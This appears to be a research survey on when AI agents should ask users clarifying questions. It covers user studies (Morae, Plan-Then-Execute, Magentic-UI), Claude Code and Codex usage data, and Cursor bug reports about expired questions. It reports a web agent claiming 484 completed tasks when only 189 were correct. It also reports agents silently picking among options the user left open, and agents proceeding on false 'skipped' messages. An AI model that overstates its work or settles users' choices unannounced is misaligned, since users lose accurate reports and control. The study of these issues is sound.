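If an agent books a suitable flight in three of four continuations after asking about the arrival deadline, but in only one of four without asking, the question's value at that point is 0.5, the difference between the two success rates. A small program called a controller learns to predict these values, and the agent learns from the same results. The researchers keep repeating the comparisons because a question's value can change as the agent improves.

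The value of asking depends on the history, so the same question can be worth asking at one point and not at another. In the continuations where the agent carries on without asking, it can still ask later. If it would do just as well by asking later, asking now has no extra value. The comparison is therefore partly between asking now and asking later, but only in the way the agent would ask later at that stage of training.

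In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero. Once it decides to let the agent carry on, it takes no further part in the conversation, so it can't save a question for a better time. The trained agent decides whether to ask any later questions.

With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. Its lead was large in travel planning (63.7 per cent against 50.5 for the next best method) but negligible in telecom support (24.9 against 24.2). *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* instead rewards questions for reducing uncertainty about what the user wants, though the answers may not change what the agent does. When this kind of signal was used to choose which questions to try in CLEAT's training, results were 3.3 points worse in the airline setting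 and 2.0 points worse in the telecom setting than with no guidance.

CLEAT's training depends on returning to the same moment with the same user goal, which is easy with a simulated user but hard with a real one. It would be even harder when the user hasn't decided yet, because asking the potter about refunds might lead her to form a preference, and she couldn't then go back to not having one.

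## User studies of systems that pause or speak up during work

The simulated users in most of these tests have a stored answer, but a real person may work out what she wants only when an agent shows her the options. Researchers can observe this in user studies. *Morae* (2025), by Peng, Li and colleagues, describes a web agent of the same name for blind and low-vision people. The agent pauses when it reaches a choice that the user's request doesn't settle.

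### Choices that appear only with the options

Before building Morae, the researchers gave four blind or low-vision people an existing type of web agent for a week. They sent it 638 queries for everyday tasks, of which 576 asked for something the website could do. The agent reported that it had completed 484 of these. Annotators who checked the logs and screenshots found that it had completed 189 correctly. It had failed at 113, and in the other 182 it had made a choice the user had left open.

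In 107 of those 182 cases, the request lacked a necessary detail, such as the date of a flight. In many of these, the user had probably already decided but hadn't said so, since people who book flights usually know when they want to travel. In the other 75, several options fitted the request equally well and the agent picked one arbitrarily. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water on Target's website. Several drinks tied for the lowest price but differed in flavour and customer rating. The agent put one in the cart and didn't mention the others.

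The participant could hardly have stated this choice beforehand. They had asked for the lowest price, and nobody could know before seeing the search results that this would leave a tie. An agent could ask upfront for a favourite flavour, but someone who usually buys lime might take cherry if it has much better reviews. The agent would also have to ask about every other feature that might break a tie.

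The agent may discover the choice about the last blue bowl only through its own work on the page. The tied drinks, by contrast, were on sale before the participant typed the request, so an agent could find them by searching and ask before it put anything in the cart. The question would come partway through the task but cause no rework. In the field study, the agent typically needed the user's input at about the third of four or five steps.

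In follow-up interviews, the participants hadn't realised in 95 per cent of the ambiguous cases that other options existed, though only four people were interviewed, about a few tasks each. A sighted user might have noticed the other drinks while watching the agent, but not if she had left it to work alone. An agent that makes a choice and then reports it would therefore also have to name the alternatives, or the user wouldn't know there was anything to object to.

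### Checking for a choice at every step

Morae checks for open choices before each action, using the request, the current page and its actions so far. It first identifies the critical actions, which carry out the user's stated wishes or bring up information needed to judge the options. For the sparkling water, these would include searching and sorting by price. It then generates questions, such as whether several products fit the request, and answers each with "yes", "no", "unanswerable" or "not important".

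Let A be 1 if any answer is "yes", and 0 otherwise. Let I be 1 if the agent has recorded enough detail for the user to make an informed decision. The agent then follows these rules:

- If critical actions remain, carry them out.
- If A = 0, continue with the task.
- If A = 1 and I = 0, gather more details.
- If A = 1 and I = 1, pause and ask.

Here the agent asks about a choice on reaching it, but does some preparation first. The third rule keeps the agent from asking which water the user wants before it has read the flavours and ratings. When it pauses, it builds a small form that works with a screen reader, for example one with a button for each drink.

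Peng and colleagues tested the procedure on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which contained an open choice. If a task needed a pause, the agent succeeded only by pausing at the step the annotators had marked. On the other tasks, it had to finish without pausing. The comparison included OpenAI's web agent Operator and three simpler versions of Morae. The first had only an instruction to pause when preferences were unclear. The second based its checking questions on the first page and reused them throughout. The third wrote new questions at each step but didn't put critical actions first. Morae and the simpler versions all ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

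| Agent | Success when a pause was needed (%) | Success when none was needed (%) | Overall success (%) | Pause precision (%) | Pause recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 18.0 | 33.1 | 25.5 | 60.0 | 18.6 |
| Checks written at the start | 32.3 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 30.2 | 40.8 |
| New checks at each step | 41.1 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 57.9 |
| Operator | 50.8 | 55.5 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 59.1 |
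| Morae | 65.6 | 44.8 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

Checks based on the first page did worse than checks that took account of each new page, which would be expected if many choices appear only later. Putting critical actions first made a bigger difference. Without that step, the agent often paused before it had sorted the products or found out enough for the user to decide. However, the scoring counts any early pause as a mistake, so the test can't show whether users would have minded an early question.

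Morae did slightly better than Operator overall. It did 14.8 percentage points better on tasks that needed a pause but 10.7 points worse on tasks that didn't. About four in ten of its pauses were premature or unnecessary.

### What people chose when the agent paused

Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI (the agent from the field study) on nine tasks. The tasks involved shopping at Target, changing calendar entries and editing documents.

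| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the participant's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Completion time (seconds) | 56 | 87 | 129 |

The researchers also measured how much the final choices varied, using entropy:

D = −Σ p(x) · log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability that option x ends up as the choice. D is zero if everyone gets the same option. It was 0.22 with TaxyAI, 0.86 with Operator and 1.58 with Morae. An agent that chose at random would also score high, so variety alone isn't a benefit. Together with the better match to preferences, though, it suggests that people wanted different things and that the other agents' automatic choices had hidden this.

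Besides pausing, Morae announced its actions with sounds, while Operator worked in a remote browser that participants' screen readers couldn't read. Better accessibility may therefore explain some of the extra completed tasks. The study also provides little evidence about long jobs, because one answer was usually enough to clear up a task in the field data. People who welcome one question may not welcome ten during a longer task. One participant was happy to let the agent carry on alone, but thought other users might want more pauses and suggested letting each person set the level of pausing.

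### Taking part in the plan or in its execution

A system can also involve the user by showing her its whole plan or each proposed action, without asking about any particular choice. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared these approaches in a study of 248 people recruited online. An agent based on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for each of six simulated tasks and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. The table shows how often the result was correct.

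| Task | Original plan | Neither (%) | Execution only (%) | Planning only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Set alarms | Good | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average of all six tasks | | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Editing helped when the plan had a fault that people could see. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one of them unless a participant split the step. When the plan was already good, participants' edits tended to make it worse.

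In the travel task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Editing the plan didn't prevent this, while people who checked each action could catch the mistake once the itineraries appeared. Even so, fewer than a quarter of them got a correct result. The timing resembles the sparkling-water case, but here the request already determined which itinerary was right, so participants were correcting an error.

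He et al. conclude that involving users in execution has more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. The evidence is narrow, because involving users in execution significantly improved correctness only in the travel task. Taking part in both stages increased participants' mental workload, and people were less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in.

Participants in this study had no preferences of their own to add. If one had changed the alarm to a time they preferred, the scoring would have counted the change as damage. Participants also couldn't return to the plan after execution began, and one said they would rather plan, test, observe and then plan again.

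People use plans to express preferences when a system lets them. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that combines joint planning with questions during the work. The lead agent asks about the request if it seems unclear, then shows a list of steps, which the user can edit and has to accept before work starts. If the plan later fails, the agent writes a new one for the user's approval.

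Once work is under way, the lead agent may ask the user for clarification or help only after the other agents have failed. The researchers arrived at this rule by trying out the system, since they had no objective standard for when to interrupt someone. The rule suits choices that stop the work, such as what to buy when a product has sold out. Under this rule, the lead agent wouldn't ask about the sparkling water, because an agent can pick one of the tied drinks without anything going wrong.

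Mozannar and colleagues tested the system with a simulated user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark in which each question has one correct answer. When the simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each task, accuracy rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent. The agent asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks, so those requests can't account for the whole gain. The simulated user also commented on the plan before work began and supplied the final answer itself in 18 per cent of tasks, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from early help and how much from later help.

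Twelve people used Magentic-UI for an hour, running three tasks at once, such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium tickets. Seven edited a plan before accepting it, usually to add personal preferences. Ten changed something while the agent was working, with mixed success. Some changes corrected bad guesses, as when the agent assumed that a visitor to the Seattle Aquarium didn't live in Washington state. Five participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was underspecified, and two preferred to get several questions at once.

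Participants were less keen on some requests for approval. Six thought the agent didn't need permission to add an item to a shopping cart. When the agent requests approval, the user can only accept or reject a choice it has already made, and four participants wanted a third option.

### Offers of help during other work

For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues studied people who were busy with their own work. They added a feature called ProAIDE to a code editor made by JetBrains, and 15 professional developers used it for five days. It offered suggestions for improving code quality at three moments:

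- after a commit, when the developer had saved a finished set of changes to the project's history
- after the developer had declined an edit proposed by the AI
- when the developer's request to the AI looked ambiguous.

Developers opened 52 per cent of the 155 offers made after a commit and 46 per cent of the 35 prompted by an ambiguous request. Of the 39 offers that followed a declined edit, they opened 31 per cent and dismissed 62 per cent. Kuo and colleagues attribute the pattern to timing, since a commit is a natural breakpoint.

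But the offers also differed in content. After a commit, the system offered to review finished work, whereas after a declined edit it offered more suggestions to a developer who had just turned one down. One participant compared those suggestions to advertising. The gap between 52 and 46 per cent is too small to mean much with so few ambiguous requests.

Developers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to code the assistant offered unprompted, compared with 101 seconds when they had started the conversation themselves. The researchers think this suggests that well-timed offers are easier to understand. However, the offers more often contained ready-to-apply changes, while 42 per cent of the responses in developer-started conversations were example code, which probably takes longer to read and adapt.

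Participants who tested Sidecar had less to interrupt, because they used it while waiting for the agent. Sidecar is the panel that lists an agent's unannounced decisions and suggests directions. Pu and colleagues recorded 119 waits, typically of a little over a minute. With the panel, participants spent 13 per cent of the waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35 per cent without it. They opened 45 of the panel's 112 items and dismissed five. The dismissal rate can't be compared with the 62 per cent dismissed after declined edits, because people could ignore the panel without clicking anything.

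While the agent was still working, six participants used the panel to catch a decision they didn't want. One saw what sort of game the agent was building, realised they might want something else and stepped in. Without the panel, the same person hadn't understood what the agent was doing until the finished screen appeared. This is a practical advantage of reporting a choice immediately instead of in a closing summary.

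Another participant was making a restaurant advertisement with dogs in it. The panel suggested giving the dogs more personality. The participant thought this was beside the point, but got the idea of ending on the restaurant's logo from reading it. The participant formed this preference only after seeing a first clip that wasn't promotional enough. A designer in the study, however, did not want to hear about the choice of algorithm, which she had deliberately left to the agent. She would have preferred to hear about spacing and fonts.

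### Applying findings about offers to questions

Bui and Evangelopoulos distinguish research on suggestions, in which a system anticipates something useful to do, from research on clarification, in which it asks before acting when it is unsure what the user wants. ProAIDE made suggestions. Even when a request was ambiguous, it offered guidance and code improvements instead of asking for the missing information. Morae asked for clarification. Sidecar suggested directions to explore and also listed decisions the agent had already made about choices left open.

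Findings about when to offer help probably apply to questions too, since they depend partly on what the person is doing at the time. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite a two-month study in which delaying code suggestions in response to developers' feedback raised the acceptance rate from 4.9 to 18.6 per cent. If a question isn't blocking its work, an agent could similarly wait until the developer's next commit to ask it.

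The response rates don't apply to the potter's case, because a developer can ignore an offer, as LookOut's users could, but the potter eventually has to answer a question about refunds. If she replied at a bad moment, that would count as engagement even if she resented the interruption. She may also have to answer before the next commit.

A short question right after a user declines an edit might get a useful answer, even though users in the JetBrains study dismissed further suggestions at a high rate at that point. Someone who has just rejected an edit often knows what was wrong with it. The study didn't test whether asking would work better.

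### Satisfaction and results

Participants mostly liked these systems, but their ratings are a poor guide to the quality of the work. Magentic-UI scored 74.6 and ProAIDE 72.8 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ease-of-use questionnaire. Yet only five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted to use it frequently, and only 27 per cent of the JetBrains developers rated the AI's suggestions reliable.

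Trust can be just as misleading. Three of the plans in *Plan-Then-Execute* were flawed, yet 79 to 97 per cent of the people who couldn't edit them trusted each one to produce a correct result. One Magentic-UI user noticed the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website but trusted it anyway.

Two of the studies with real users measured results directly. Peng and colleagues counted completed tasks and matching choices, while He and colleagues checked whether tasks were done correctly. The JetBrains researchers didn't collect any code, for privacy reasons, so their evidence of the system's effect on the work comes mainly from developers' reports. The Sidecar study recorded attention, behavior and opinions but didn't score the finished applications and videos.

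*Plan-Then-Execute* had 248 participants, but the other studies each had between 4 and 16. A study that small can reveal a problem, such as agents choosing between equally good options without telling the user, but it is too small to estimate how common the problem is among other users. Many of the participants also knew AI tools well, and the Sidecar participants all came from one large technology company.

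Novelty may have raised the ratings. Five of the 16 people who tried Sidecar mentioned novelty as a reason for their engagement. In the JetBrains study, the share of offers that developers opened stayed steady over the five days, but the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8. The researchers take the steady rate as a sign of lasting value, but people who found the offers annoying may have stopped using the editor, leaving the more receptive ones. The Morae sessions lasted only two hours, so users rated their choices before experiencing the consequences.

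## Records and designs of coding agents in use

Most of the user studies followed a small group of people for a few hours or days. Companies that run coding agents have records of hundreds of thousands of sessions in which people worked on their own projects.

### Why Claude Code stops and why people interrupt it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more as tasks got harder, but Claude's questions increased faster.

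The researchers then had Claude group the reasons for 500,000 human interruptions and the reasons Claude itself stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops working. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
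| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Nearly half of Claude's stops (35 plus 13 per cent) were about open choices. But the figures don't distinguish developers who hadn't decided from those who had a preferred approach and hadn't mentioned it.

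Some of the corrections in the first row probably supplied unstated answers that Claude could have asked for. The 5 per cent for changed requirements counts only people who interrupted Claude while it was working. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most people could wait and put a new requirement in their next message. The figure therefore doesn't show that people rarely change their minds, and it can't be used to estimate e, the chance that an early answer proves wrong.

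Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check Claude's classifications. They also warn that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. The figures don't show how far into the work each question came.

Claude users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. Experienced users were also about twice as likely to let Claude act without approval for each step. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in when necessary. Watching would help when an agent makes a choice and reports it, since someone may notice a bad choice early. But experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

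### Later usage data

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each one as made by the person or by Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

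Claude therefore made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions. Some of these were probably open choices that it settled without asking, and others may have been choices the user had told it to make. The classifier identified who made each decision, but not when it was made or whether Claude told the user.

A typical session had about four turns, with around ten actions by Claude in each. An agent that holds a question until the end of such a turn delays it by only a few actions, so the exact timing matters little. Timing matters more in long turns, and by January 2026 the longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

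Data on Codex suggest that its users also give instructions in stages. Johnston and colleagues estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request in a sample from May 2026. The first request in a conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. They suggest that people ask for the largest piece of work first and then make narrower refinements. Some refinements may be choices people made only after seeing a result, but others would correct the agent's mistakes or add details people had forgotten to mention.

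Johnston and colleagues also measured how long agents were active each day. They excluded gaps of more than 30 minutes because the agent was often waiting for the user or paused during them. That makes sense for measuring the agent's work, but it removes the longest delays that a blocking question can cause.

Comparing sessions with early questions to those with late ones wouldn't show which timing is better, because nobody varied the timing in these sessions. Agents ask more on harder tasks, which are also more likely to fail, so questions could appear to cause failures that are due to difficulty. Success also differed with the user's expertise. In Anthropic's later study, 15 per cent of sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices may also have more undecided choices, so a difference in results could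 reflect who was using the agent and not when it asked.

The outcome measures also have limits. A session counted as a verified success only if its record contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The potter's page could pass every test and still have a refund rule that she regrets a month later.

### Questions and a plan before work

Some products let the user separate planning from building. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry compares the agent in plan mode to a simple chatbot, but with automatic approval the agent can take many steps alone and ask for clarification as needed. For Codex, a June 2026 reply on OpenAI's developer forum, reposted as *Similar to Claude code* (2026), recommends telling the agent to inspect the project, ask clarifying questions and propose a plan for building and checking the work before it changes anything.

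This is a form of asking upfront, except that the agent can look around first and the user approves a plan as well as answering questions. Approval is weaker evidence that the user has decided than an answer to a question, since the potter might skim past the words "store credit". A plan may also miss choices that come up only during building, such as what to do about the last blue bowl.

Early in 2026, Codex made it hard for an agent to ask about problems it found while building. *Agent IDE*, another project's copy of the Codex code, contains a change by Charley Cunningham that describes the question tool as available only in plan mode. The instructions for default mode told the agent it couldn't use the tool. An agent that found the bowl problem while building would have had to choose for itself or end its turn with an ordinary message.

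A plan can also replace the conversation that produced it. Codex users can approve a plan and have a fresh session carry it out. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November 2026 fix that ensured the new session receives the full approved plan. Starting afresh could prevent the agent from confusing old assumptions with current requirements, a problem Li and colleagues suspected in *SWE-Clar*. But the agent in the new session may not know why a decision was made. If the owner chose store credit only because she thought card refunds carried a fee, the plan should include that reason. Otherwise, the agent could discover that refunds are free and not realise that this is worth telling her.

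### Blocking questions during work

A blocking question lets an agent raise a choice it discovers while building. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude writes the question and the options, the developer's application shows them to the user, and Claude stays paused until the application returns the user's selection.

The question can stay open indefinitely. If the user might take longer to reply than the program can reasonably keep running, the developer can have it exit and later resume from the saved session. The potter could then think about refunds for two days without losing the question or the work, but the session would make no progress during that time.

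### Non-blocking questions in Codex

OpenAI's developer guide *Async tool calling* explains how to avoid that delay by marking a tool as asynchronous, so that the model doesn't have to wait for its result.

OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can ask while continuing work that doesn't depend on the reply. If the user doesn't respond, Astra makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for an answer on consequential decisions.

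This combines several approaches to an open choice. If the potter didn't answer a question about refunds, Astra would have to judge whether the refund rule was consequential. It might treat the rule as routine, because it is easy to change before the page opens, and settle it without her.

Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026), a blog post about test versions released at the start of September, describes the mechanism in more detail, based on changes to OpenAI's public code:

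1. The agent sends one or more questions, each with suggested answers if it has any.
2. The tool immediately tells the agent that Codex has accepted the questions, and the agent continues working.
3. Codex shows the questions to the user.
4. When the user replies, Codex adds the answers to a later turn.

Only the main agent has this tool, so a subordinate agent given part of the job can't use it to ask the user a question. Vaughan recommends grouping open questions into one call and using the older blocking tool when the whole next step depends on the answer.

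Daniel Vaughan's *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* explains that Codex initially shows only a count of waiting questions in the terminal. The user can open them when she likes, move between them without losing half-written answers, or return to the message she was typing. This is close to what McFarlane called negotiated interruption. Codex also puts the question's text, shortened if necessary, before her answer, which should help the agent match a late reply to the right question.

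The user can skip a question, but the agent then receives no reply and can't tell whether she wants it to choose or is still thinking. Neither of Vaughan's posts mentions a way for the agent to withdraw a question after finding the answer itself. In Wang and colleagues' model of pending questions, whether an agent should ask before searching sometimes depended on whether it could withdraw the question.

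The tool for asking asynchronous questions isn't available in every session. OpenAI changed Astra's instructions so that it uses these questions only when the tool is available, according to NewReleases' *github openai/codex rust-v0.153.4*, a copy of OpenAI's release notes from September 2026. Releasebot's copy of the notes shows that OpenAI was still improving how the questions appear on screen at the end of October. These sources describe what the tool does but don't measure how well Astra chooses when to use it or how often Astra's assumptions are wrong.

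### Questions that expire or get lost

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have reported that their answers to the agent's blocking questions can fail to reach it. In *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a bug report from spring 2026, Devin Baillie described an agent that received the message "Questions skipped by the user" when the user had skipped nothing. The message was identical to the one for a real skip, so agents took it as permission to continue.

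Baillie left eight sets of questions unanswered over about 15 hours. Each time, the agent received the false message, after a delay of between 18 minutes and more than three hours. In an earlier overnight session, the message had come after about 44 seconds. At least once, it reached the agent while Baillie was filling in the answers.

Cursor staff confirmed the fault. When the connection dropped after inactivity, the software closed the pending question with an empty result, which it then turned into the message about skipping. Another user in the same thread returned to find the questions still on screen, although the agent had already changed the files and finished. Answering them then could leave the session stuck, as if the agent were still working.

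In June 2026, another user posted *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, reporting that a question could expire while they were typing and that their answer was then permanently lost. A Cursor staff member replied that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically. The user then tested version 3.7.40 by leaving the panel untouched, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without submitting it. All three questions expired, and each time the agent received a message that the user had skipped the question. The staff member acknowledged that this shouldn't happen and passed the details to the engineers.

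In a later reply to Baillie, Cursor staff said that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting and the question stays open if the connection drops. Baillie had asked for separate messages for an expired question and a deliberate skip. Cursor instead tried to remove every case where a question could be skipped without the user choosing to. The two threads don't show how many people lost answers.

In Codex, if a user interrupted a set of questions partway through, the model didn't receive the answers already given, according to the notes on a February 2026 change, also preserved in *Agent IDE*. Someone who had settled the currency and stopped to think about refunds could therefore have had to answer the currency question again.

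Time limits are likely to cause the most trouble for undecided choices, because they take longer to answer. If a question expires while the potter is looking up what her payment company charges for refunds, the agent goes ahead without her on the choice she was taking most seriously. The false message makes this worse, because the agent may then report that she declined to choose, and she may have no reason to check what it chose.
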